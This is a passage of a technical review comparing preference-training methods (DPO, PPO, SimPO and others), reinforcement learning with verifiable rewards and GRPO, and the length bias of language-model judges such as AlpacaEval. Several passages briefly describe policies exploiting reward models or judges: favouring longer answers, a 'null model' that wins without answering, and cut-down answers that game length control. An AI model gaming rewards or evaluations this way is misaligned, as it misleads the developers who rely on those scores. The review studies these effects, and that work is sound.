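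Predictions about failure are less well supported. Xiao and colleagues rate RLHF "strong" and DPO "weak" on data unlike the training data, and they attribute the difference to RLHF's explicit reward and DPO's implicit one. The main measurement they cite, from Lin and colleagues, is thin evidence for these ratings. Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of reward about equally accurate on familiar data, and DPO's implicit reward about 3% less accurate on average across five unfamiliar datasets.

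For the level axis, Liu, Fang and colleagues offer plausible trade-offs but don't cite measurements for them. They say token-level training takes more computation and is more sensitive to noise, and step-level training needs a reliable way to divide a solution into steps and may perfect single steps at the expense of the whole solution.

None of the five schemes sorts algorithms mainly by whether the loss depends only on the gap between two answers, though this property explains a known failure. Such a loss can lower the probability of both answers. Xiao and colleagues report that the probability of chosen answers falls during standard DPO training, and that developers counter this by adding a term that raises it directly. They discuss this remedy under kinds of feedback, while Liu, Fang and colleagues discuss it under model properties. A reader who looks only under online methods can therefore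 easily miss its use in iterative reasoning preference optimization, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

### Performance

To predict performance, a category would have to separate better methods from worse ones when everything else is equal. Liu, Fang and colleagues supply some data for such a test, though they don't use it that way. They trained nine methods from four starting models, with a setup taken from the SimPO paper, and averaged each result over six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Sorting the nine by whether their loss uses a reference model gives the following ranges:

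| Starting model | Score before preference training | Four methods with a reference model | Five methods without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 25.4 | 26.0 to 28.6 | 25.2 to 31.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 31.9 | 33.9 to 34.8 | 31.7 to 35.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 34.9 | 34.0 to 34.2 | 32.6 to 33.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 38.6 | 37.3 to 38.5 | 37.3 to 38.7 |

The methods with a reference model are DPO, IPO, KTO and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO. Those without one are ORPO, SimPO, SLiC, contrastive preference optimization and RRHF, which ranks answers by their average log-probability.

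For three of the four starting models, the ranges overlap, and the differences inside a box are larger than the difference between the boxes' averages. The exception is the instruct version of Mistral, which had already been trained to follow instructions. On that model, every method with a reference model beat every method without one, though all nine scored below the model they started from. A reference model that limits damage to existing abilities would produce this pattern. But it doesn't recur with the instruct version of Llama, and the margins are small enough that a second run might change them.

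Liu, Fang and colleagues also cite a study that compared DPO with two reference-free variants and found DPO consistently better. In their own results, however, SimPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on the Llama base model and lost by 0.4 or 0.5 on the other three models.

The number of answers per label is no better a predictor. RRHF, the only list-wise method of the nine, came last on both base models and first on the instruct version of Llama. KTO, the only one that learns from single labels, came second on both base models and tied for last on the instruct version of Llama. Because each of these categories has only one method, the data can't separate the effect of the category from that of the method.

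Methods that directly raise the probability of good answers have no clear advantage either, even though DPO's probabilities fall because it lacks a term that does this. On the Llama base model, the two best methods and the two worst all have such a term.

These tests are also a poor measure of what preference training is for, since none of them measures which answers people prefer. And a single test can account for most of a method's lead in the averages. ORPO's lead of 3 points on the Mistral base model comes mainly from instruction following, where it scored 28.4 and no other method scored above 12.9. On the other five tests, its lead over KTO is 0.4 points.

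Liu, Fang and colleagues write that ORPO "consistently achieves the highest average scores" on the two base models. Their table supports this for Mistral, but on Llama ORPO scores 34.5, behind SLiC, KTO and SimPO.

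## How reinforcement learning for reasoning reorganized the surveys

As late as December 2024, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models could still be mainly about preference methods. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (2024) explains the basics of reinforcement learning, introduces well-known models trained with it, and then covers RLHF, its variant that uses AI labels, and DPO. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason largely from rewards computed by a program. Later surveys kept the preference methods but gave them a smaller part.

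### Rewards that a program can check

RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker. For a math problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task it runs the code against tests. Training for Mistral's reasoning model Magistral used symbolic-math software and a C++ compiler for these checks. Developers often add a reward for format, such as writing the reasoning between special markers. Some also use the word "verifiable" loosely. Magistral's training included a classifier to check that the model reasoned in the user's language, but a classifier is a trained model that makes errors of its own.

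A preference label ranks one answer above another even if both are wrong, whereas a checker marks each answer as right or wrong. Developers who use a checker no longer need labelers, a trained reward model or the Bradley-Terry assumption, but they can only train on problems whose answers a program can check.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may not need many problems with checkers. The Chinese company Alibaba used 3,995 of them in the main reasoning stage of training its Qwen 3 models. Over 170 training steps, one model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is four or five problems. The model had also already trained on long worked solutions, so it did not learn to reason from the 3,995 problems alone.

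### How GRPO turns right and wrong into updates

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

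A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division. The table shows the difference for groups of eight:

| Right answers | GRPO, each right | GRPO, each wrong | Dr. GRPO, each right | Dr. GRPO, each wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update | no update | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
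| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages when half the answers in a group are correct and triples them when only one answer differs from the rest. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO considers this a bias.

GRPO scores each answer against its group instead of using a value model as PPO does. This removes a network, but every token in an answer gets the same advantage, while PPO's advantage can vary from token to token. A mistaken step in a solution that still ends correctly is therefore reinforced along with the rest, a problem that process reward models address.

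In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang and colleagues derive GRPO's update and write that GRPO takes a single update step on each batch of answers. If that were strictly true, its clipping would do nothing, because no token's probability has changed before the first step. Yet several variants in the same survey adjust the clipping limits, which makes sense only if developers take several steps per batch or train on answers from a slightly older policy.

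The survey also contains two opposite accounts of how GRPO affects answer length. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. According to one passage, this can bias the model towards shorter answers, but according to another, on Dr. GRPO, it makes answers longer. Both effects are possible. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token is weighted by −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Among right answers, the same division reinforces the tokens of short ones more. The net effect depends on how often the policy is right, which neither passage mentions.

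### New categories for new problems

Wang and colleagues classify RLVR methods by the choice of prompts, the source of the answers, and the weight each token gets. The 2024 schemes for preference learning mostly had counterparts to the last two, but did not treat the choice of prompts as a main axis. Any preference pair moves the policy, so a developer could use whatever prompts the dataset contained. The choice matters more under GRPO, because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives no learning signal. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all the answers will be right in 66% of groups of eight. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight will be wrong equally often.

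Developers have responded in several ways:

- DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all got the same reward. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does this too and then refills the batch with useful groups.
- In Absolute Zero, the policy invents its own programming tasks and then solves them. It earns 1 minus its success rate for inventing a task, or nothing if it never succeeds, so the most rewarding tasks are those it can only just solve.
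- Hybrid Post-Training (HPT) switches to supervised fine-tuning on a worked solution when the policy does too badly on a problem. By default, Llama models need more than two right answers in eight to stay with reinforcement learning, so the example group would get a worked solution. Qwen models need only one right answer.

The weight each token gets has produced even more variants, and they conflict. Wang and colleagues give enough detail to compare six:

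| Method | Divides the advantage by | Adjusts for answer length by dividing by | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the group's standard deviation | each answer's own length | yes |
| DAPO | the group's standard deviation | the group's total length | no |
| Dr. GRPO | nothing | nothing | no |
| Magistral | the whole batch's standard deviation | the group's total length | no |
| Lite PPO | the whole batch's standard deviation | the group's total length | no |
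| Reinforce-Rej | nothing, and doesn't subtract the mean | the group's total length | no |

The Reinforce-Rej paper argues that normalizing the reward contributes very little and that GRPO's advantage over simpler methods comes from ignoring groups in which every answer is wrong. But Lite PPO includes normalization as one of its two changes to GRPO. Wang and colleagues describe each position under its own heading and don't say which is right.

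These details can matter a lot. DAPO reports that plain GRPO reached only 30% on the 2024 AIME in its large-scale setup, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Most of the RLVR methods in the table have no KL penalty to a reference model, so little of the DPO surveys' concern with reference models has carried over.

### One survey, two editions

Wang and colleagues published the first edition of their survey in July 2024 as *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*. The current edition, which cites work from 2026, replaces "alignment" in the title with "post-training". The first edition dealt almost entirely with learning from preferences. In the current one, the method chapters have 35 pages on RLVR, 6 on online methods for human and AI feedback, and 12 on offline DPO methods. Preference methods therefore fill about a third of those chapters, though they also appear in the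 background chapter.

Much of the old material moved under broader headings. Alternatives to the KL penalty, for example, are now under regularization. Nash learning still has a section. It treats preference training as a game between two policies, so it can handle labelers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The first edition ended its review with a section on papers that compared DPO, PPO and their relatives, but the current table of contents has no such section. Appendix tables instead list each paper's base model, training data, benchmarks and the methods it compared.

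The tone has also changed. The first edition often followed its description of a method with an objection. Its reviewers wrote that LiPO, a list-wise method, would be more convincing if it had worked on larger models, and that PRO's developers had not tried their method on practical tasks. The current edition's entries on RLVR methods usually end with the method's update coefficient. These coefficients make algorithms much easier to compare on paper, but they give readers less help in judging whether the algorithms work.

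The first edition's advice on benchmarks now looks dated. Wang and colleagues complained that researchers were testing alignment methods on GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark, and wanted them to use tests of truthfulness and toxicity instead. Researchers now test the methods in the survey's longest chapters mainly on mathematics.

The terminology has also shifted. The current abstract gives DPO as its example of RLHF, and PPO and GRPO as examples of RLVR. But PPO made RLHF work for InstructGPT, and the survey's background chapter calls it the dominant RLHF algorithm at scale. A newcomer who read only the abstract could conclude that RLHF is an offline method and that PPO was introduced with reasoning models.

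The survey still covers human data. Its background chapter describes a 2022 study in which Anthropic chose labelers for their writing ability and accepted that researchers and labelers agreed on only about 63% of pairs. Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, neither of which a program could have checked. A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both learned both qualities.

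### Human feedback in the other surveys

Other surveys incorporated reasoning differently. *LLM Post-Training* (February 2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives RLHF and its AI-feedback variant a subsection each among its reinforcement-learning techniques. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (July 2025) has a section comparing results across alignment and reasoning settings.

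That section attributes DPO's wins over PPO on film-review sentiment and Reddit summaries to noise in PPO's estimates. It also states that DPO "solves the constrained optimization problem analytically", but only DPO's derivation is analytical, and developers still have to minimize its loss step by step.

By September 2025, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models could treat human feedback as a side topic. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) covers reinforcement learning at every stage of a model's life cycle but gives classic alignment methods "only a brief overview", on the grounds that thorough surveys of them already exist.

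Because the overview is so brief, a reader who relied on it would expect RLHF to improve general abilities at any model size. It reports that RLHF improves performance on nearly all language tests, which matches the main claim of Anthropic's 2022 study. Wang and colleagues, writing at greater length, add that this held for models of 13 and 52 billion parameters, while RLHF made smaller models worse on standard tests. InstructGPT's performance also fell on several public tests.

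### Does RLVR add ability or draw it out?

In April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* challenged the common belief that RLVR teaches models new ways to reason. Its main finding is that the base model can already produce the reasoning that the RLVR model uses. The range of problems the model could solve often narrowed during training. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

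A model's average score can rise while the range of problems it can solve narrows. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With a single attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 200 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 98% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first. Which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can make and whether anyone can recognize a correct answer among them.

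The claim that RLVR's reasoning was already in the base model needs a similar qualification. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so nearly any proof is technically already there. The more useful question is how many attempts it takes to find one. If a base model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts and the trained model writes it half the time, users would reasonably call that a new ability. If the base model already managed it once in ten, RLVR mainly made it more reliable. The 2025 results are most convincing for problems of the second kind.

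GRPO's arithmetic gives a reason to expect such a limit. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will contain a right answer less than 1% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups. Wang and colleagues say that online reinforcement learning collapses when the model can't produce any correct answers, and that it helps strong base models far more than weak ones. When HPT switches to worked solutions, it brings in outside solutions that the policy can't find by itself, as distillation does.

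But the limit may lie in the training recipe as much as in the base model. The developers of ProRL found that RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty to a fixed reference model grows until it swamps the reward. They periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy so that training can continue. Khatri and colleagues (2026), in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to reward as a function of compute C:

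reward = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which training has achieved half the total gain, and B controls how quickly the curve rises. With r₀ = 0.3, A = 0.7 and B = 1, the reward reaches 0.5 at C_mid and 0.62 at four times that compute, and more compute cannot raise it past 0.7. But longer answers and larger batches raised A, so a ceiling measured under one set of training choices may not be the base model's ceiling.

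The order of problems is another such choice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take models beyond the base model. This might work because training on easier problems first makes right answers to hard ones more frequent, so GRPO more often has a right answer to reinforce. If the policy's success rate on a hard problem rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the chance that a group of eight sampled answers contains a right one rises from under 1% to 34%.

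The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2025 paper tested six popular RLVR algorithms, found that they performed about equally well, and concluded that *current* methods had not realized reinforcement learning's potential. Success with a different training schedule would not contradict that conclusion.

Surveys can leave readers unaware of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or draws out what the base model already has. Wang and colleagues write that RLVR serves to "cultivate" reasoning, which suggests that training adds the ability. In the next sentence they write that DeepSeek-R1 showed it can "elicit" reasoning from a base model, which suggests that the ability was already there. They describe R1-Zero's checking its own work and changing strategy as behaviors that emerged without instruction. They don't consider how often the base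 model already did these things, although its pretraining text surely included worked solutions. They cover ProRL under KL regularization, as a fix for stalled training, but don't connect it to whether longer training adds ability.

### What preference training is still used for

A checker that rewards only accuracy and format does not ensure readable output. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only those rewards, and the model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models in this run because it expected the policy to exploit them. For R1, it added three other stages and used reward models for helpfulness and safety only at the end.

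| Model | Training after pretraining, in order | Where preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Worked solutions; RLVR; fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected samples; reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks | Last stage, through reward models |
| Qwen 3, largest models | Worked solutions; RLVR; fine-tuning to combine quick and long-reasoning modes; general reinforcement learning | Probably the last stage, through model-based scores |
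| Tülu 3 | Example answers; preference pairs; RLVR | Middle stage |
| OLMo 3, reasoning version | Example answers with reasoning; DPO; RLVR | Middle stage |

Wang and colleagues explain the order of R1's training stages by saying that preference rewards became feasible once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This is plausible because a policy that already reasons well has less to gain from exploiting a reward model's flaws, but they cite no experiment that reversed the order. Preferences also don't explain every difference between R1 and R1-Zero. Before any preference reward model was involved, worked solutions had given R1 a cleaner format, and an explicit reward for consistent language had addressed the mixing of languages. For Qwen 3, the survey mentions only "model-based scoring", which could include models that judge correctness as well as models trained on preferences.

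Both models from the Allen Institute for AI go through DPO before RLVR, so the later reinforcement learning could undo some of what DPO taught them. In OLMo 3, the RLVR stage has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the DPO model.

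## Win rates from language-model judges and the effect of answer length

Most papers on preference training use a language model to judge answers that no program can check, such as summaries or advice. They report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge picks the new model's answer over a competing answer. Most of the numbers that surveys take from these papers to compare preference methods are win rates.

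### What the developers of DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO measured

DPO's developers ran three experiments. In the first, the policy continued movie reviews, and a classifier that detects positive sentiment supplied both the training preferences and the final score, so the experiment needed no judge. In the second, the policy summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons, and PPO won 57%. In the third, GPT-4 compared the policy's replies to user requests with the preferred replies in an Anthropic dataset. The team also found that people agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with one another. When people compared DPO and PPO summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

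The developers of the later methods also relied on GPT-4 models as judges, though with different prompts and opponents:

| Method | Test prompts | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reddit posts; requests to an assistant | Human-written summaries; preferred replies in the dataset |
| KTO | Prompts from public preference datasets | Preferred answers in the datasets |
| ORPO | AlpacaEval; MT-Bench | Fixed answers from an OpenAI model; none in MT-Bench, where the judge gives a score |
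| SimPO | AlpacaEval 2; Arena-Hard; MT-Bench | Fixed answers from GPT-4 models; none in MT-Bench |

The main results for ORPO and SimPO include no human votes. Win rates from different papers also cannot be compared, because the papers use different opponents. For example, of two equally good models, one could win 61% of comparisons against Reddit summaries and the other 8% against GPT-4 Turbo.

### How AlpacaEval produces a win rate

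AlpacaEval, the benchmark that both ORPO and SimPO were evaluated on, began as a development tool for Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford. It has 805 prompts drawn from five earlier test sets. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which compares the tested model's answers with existing answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better.

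The win rate is the average of those probabilities. If the judge gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three prompts, the win rate is 50%. The baseline model scores exactly 50% against itself.

Longer answers tend to win, so a developer can raise a model's win rate without any training by prompting it to write more. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

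### What length control computes

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a probability from a sum of terms, to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge picks the new model's answer) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term)

The model term measures how much better or worse the new model is than the baseline overall. The prompt term allows for the fact that the baseline handles some prompts better than others. The length term is

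φ · tanh((length of new answer − length of baseline answer) / s)

where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The function tanh levels off at 1, so each further increase in length adds less.

The length-controlled win rate is the average verdict that the fitted regression predicts across all prompts when its length term is set to zero.

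Suppose, leaving out the prompt term for simplicity, that the model term, which stands for quality, is −0.2 and the length term is +0.8. The raw win rate is σ(0.6), or 65%. Setting the length term to zero gives the controlled win rate, σ(−0.2), or 45%. The new model appears to beat the baseline, but in the regression its whole lead comes from longer answers. A length term of 0.8 could come from φ = 1.05 and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If they were two standard deviations longer, the length term would be 1.01 and the raw win rate 69%, but the controlled rate would still be 45%.

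The length-controlled win rate is a prediction about hypothetical answers. The judge never evaluates shorter versions of the new model's answers, and the regression assumes that they would be equally good. If nearly all of the model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, there are also few cases of equal length to check the prediction against.

### How much the correction helps

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.94 before the correction and 0.98 after. These correlations imply that a model's places in the two rankings typically differed by about four before the correction and about two after. The improvement is plausible but not certain, since a bootstrap test gave a p-value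 of 0.07.

Open models with preference training lost the most from the correction. The win rate of a DPO-trained version of Mistral that picked the best of 16 answers fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and that of a KTO-trained version fell from 33.2% to 29.7%. Their answers averaged more than 2,500 characters, compared with about 2,050 for the baseline. A GPT-4 version whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had been exploiting the benchmark's length bias.

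The correction also makes the score less sensitive to instructions about length, but unevenly:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |

The gap almost disappears for Mixtral, but for the older GPT-4 it shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, because a model that must be brief may leave out something useful.

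Length control also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's worst answers down to a few characters and keep its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They now penalize large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. This reduces the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

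### Is length a bias or part of quality?

People like longer answers too, so it isn't obvious that a good measure should ignore length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

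Their experiments suggest that GPT-4 does not reward length alone. A GPT-4 answer repeated three times in a row won less than half its comparisons with the original, and answers padded with broad, unrelated detail did much worse. But a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 70.2%.

Hu and colleagues also built a version of the benchmark called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 writes five baseline answers to each prompt, in length bands from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares the new answer with the one in its own band. This removes most of the length difference before the judge sees the answers. They then had people and the judge compare GPT-4's answers under three prompts with the baseline answers. The figures are win rates in percent:

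| Prompt given to GPT-4 | People, standard baseline | Judge, standard baseline | Length-controlled rate | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

On the standard baseline, the raw win rate was much closer to people's votes than the length-controlled rate was. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the controlled rate predicts verdicts on answers of equal length, so the votes with length-matched baselines are a better test of it. Against those votes, it is off by 5.6 points for the concise answers, 1.9 for the detailed ones and 9.5 for the last group, which it wrongly ranks below the merely detailed answers. It is therefore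 more accurate than the original comparison suggests, but matching lengths beforehand was more accurate still.

These results also make the improved correlation with Chatbot Arena harder to explain. If users rewarded length as much as the judge did, correcting the judge's scores for length should not have brought the two rankings closer. One possible explanation is that detail from GPT-4 is usually worth reading, while the leaderboard also includes much weaker models whose extra words add less.

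### How much of DPO's gain is length

DPO tends to make answers longer, so some of its measured gain could come from length. Hu and colleagues tested this on Tülu 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI that has versions with and without DPO training. DPO lengthened the average answer by about 40%, for example from 204 to 283 words in the smallest model.

| Model size | Standard: before DPO | Standard: after DPO | Matched: before DPO | Matched: after DPO |
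|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.6 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| 13 billion | 4.4 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 13.2 |
| 70 billion | 7.3 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 17.9 |

Matching answer lengths reduced DPO's gain in win rate by about 1.5 points at every model size, for instance from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest model, so most of the gain remained. The relative gain shrank more. DPO more than doubled the win rate on the standard benchmark but raised it by only 55% to 64% on the length-matched one. Both measures suggest that DPO improved the answers, but by less than the standard benchmark indicated.

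*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that a reward based purely on length could reproduce most of the downstream improvements that existing reward models gave in RLHF. The reward models may have learned little beyond length, or the final evaluation may have favored length as well. In either case, a higher win rate after training doesn't show that the policy learned what the labelers cared about.

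Even with length control, a single model's win rate can change with the word limit in its prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper on training models to obey word limits, reports that changing only this limit moved the length-controlled win rate of a version of Llama 3 8B from 23% to 29%. Ordinary DPO training had raised the same base model's length-controlled rate by less, from 22.9% to 26.3%.

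*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* attributes the problem to the prompts, many of which don't imply any particular length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper proposes adding a word limit to each prompt and counting any answer over the limit as a loss. The limit is demanding because it is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. On this test, a GPT-4 Turbo version from April 2024 broke the limit 49% of the time and won 29.2% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B won 38.5%. On ordinary AlpacaEval with length control, GPT-4 Turbo won 55.0% and Llama 3 70B won 34.4%. The reversal mainly reflects how well each model follows limits, but the limits also remove the uncertainty about how long an answer should be.

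### Length bias in reward models

Language-model judges and reward models share a bias toward longer answers, so a policy trained on biased scores can do well with a biased judge. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, standard and detailed answers with ten reward models, and all ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest. People also preferred the detailed answers, so this ranking alone doesn't prove a bias.

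Huang and colleagues have stronger evidence. They took the ten reward models that ranked highest on RewardBench in August 2024, among those that output a number, and used each to judge models instructed to be brief or detailed. For eight of the ten, the instruction changed the win rate a lot. Those eight also did badly on a test for length bias, though it has only 17 examples.

Their remedy needs no new training. It fits a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts from each answer's score the curve's value at that length. For example, if answers of 2,000 characters average 3 points and answers of 1,000 characters average 2, a long answer that scored 3.4 is left with 0.4. A short one that scored 2.7 is left with 0.7, so the short answer now wins. Combined with a simple length penalty, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 percentage points across 33 reward models,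 nine of which then beat GPT-4 Turbo.

The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. Where longer answers are better, it will remove some of the quality along with the bias. The higher accuracy on RewardBench suggests that the method helped more than it hurt there.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on pairs that the reward models had labeled, with and without the correction. Without it, Gemma 2 9B's answers grew from about 1,500 characters to more than 2,100 with either of two reward models. With one of them, Gemma's average score on eight public benchmarks fell from 63.7 to 55.3. With the correction, the length-controlled win rate was about 7 points higher for Gemma and 9.5 higher for Llama 3 8B, and the benchmark scores fell less. The benchmarks have right answers, so the evidence for the benefit doesn't come only from the judge used for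 the win rates.

### Position, lists and the judge's own style

Judges can show position bias, which AlpacaEval offsets by randomizing the order of the answers, and some also favor answers that contain lists. Huang and colleagues applied their correction to headings, lists and bold text and gained about 1.8 points on RewardBench, less than they gained by correcting for length.

A judge may also favor its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same five models against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Mistral Large won 32.7% of its comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. But Mistral Large also scored the three models other than itself and the baseline 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only part of the increase looks like self-preference. All three judges ranked the five models the same way. That is reassuring for models as far apart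 as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show that the judges would agree on two versions of the same model.

The most serious fault is that a response can win without answering the question. Researchers have obtained high win rates with a "null model" that returns the same specially written text to every prompt. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to find such a response by accident, but a developer who optimizes directly against a known judge might.

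### The case for judges

Despite these faults, judges work better than the alternatives for everyday development. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users on their own questions, but a team can't wait for thousands of votes each time it changes a setting. A judge can compare 805 pairs of answers whenever the team wants, using the same instructions each time. In DPO's human study and in comparisons of AI labels with human labels, judges also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

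The correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena is good evidence that a judge can tell strong models from weak ones. Papers on preference methods usually have the harder task of ranking several versions of one model that may differ by only a point or two. Chance alone can produce differences that small. If each of the 805 verdicts were a simple win or loss, the standard error of a win rate near 40% would be about 1.7 points. Graded probabilities and identical prompts for both models reduce the error somewhat, but variation between training runs with different random seeds adds to it.

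### How papers from 2026 use judges

Developers of reasoning methods mostly avoid the problem by testing on questions with exact answers. Papers on general preference training still depend on language-model judges, though the better ones report more than a single win rate.

In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) test COALA, a method that trains a small network on top of a frozen language model. They report raw and length-controlled win rates and average answer length, with the mean and standard deviation of three runs. GPT-4o is the judge, and ties don't count. With Mistral 7B, the standard deviations of the length-controlled win rates range from 0.3 to 2.8 points across the three preference methods, so a one-point lead in a single run would often mean little.

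COALA's developers also ran a blind survey that collected 107 human responses. On the education dataset, people chose COALA's answers 39.1% of the time and DPO's 28.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data, the judge's controlled win rates were almost equal, at 40.9% for COALA and 40.7% for DPO. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because people chose among four methods while the judge compared each method with GPT-4.

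He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, rely on AlpacaEval 2 alone. Their method gives each preference pair its own β, based on how important and how certain a language model judges the difference between the answers to be. They treat the length-controlled win rate as the main result. This choice matters because Gemma 3 4B, before any further training, has a raw win rate of 55.0% against GPT-4 Turbo but a length-controlled rate of 39.0%.

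The best version of He and colleagues' method scored 1.07 points higher than ordinary DPO on Gemma and 0.10 higher on Qwen3 4B, but 1.34 lower on Mistral and 0.61 lower on Llama. They chose DPO's β from three values by its score on the test itself, and chose the best version of their own method the same way from a larger set of options, which gave it more chances for a lucky score. Their recommended default, which doesn't depend on picking the best result, scored below DPO on all three models for which they report it. They acknowledge that controlling for length leaves other effects of phrasing and presentation in the judge's verdicts, and list human evaluation as future work.

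## Controlled comparisons of the algorithms

In a controlled comparison, researchers apply several methods to the same starting model with the same training data and score the results on the same tests. This removes most of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare, but it's still unclear what counts as treating the methods equally. A shared learning rate (the size of each update) may suit only one method. If researchers tune the rate for each method, the result depends on how thoroughly they search.

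### DPO against PPO

In 2024, DPO and related methods led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, relied on PPO. To explain the mismatch, Xu and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that DPO can favor answers no labeler has seen, and they trained models with both methods on dialogue, safety and programming tasks.

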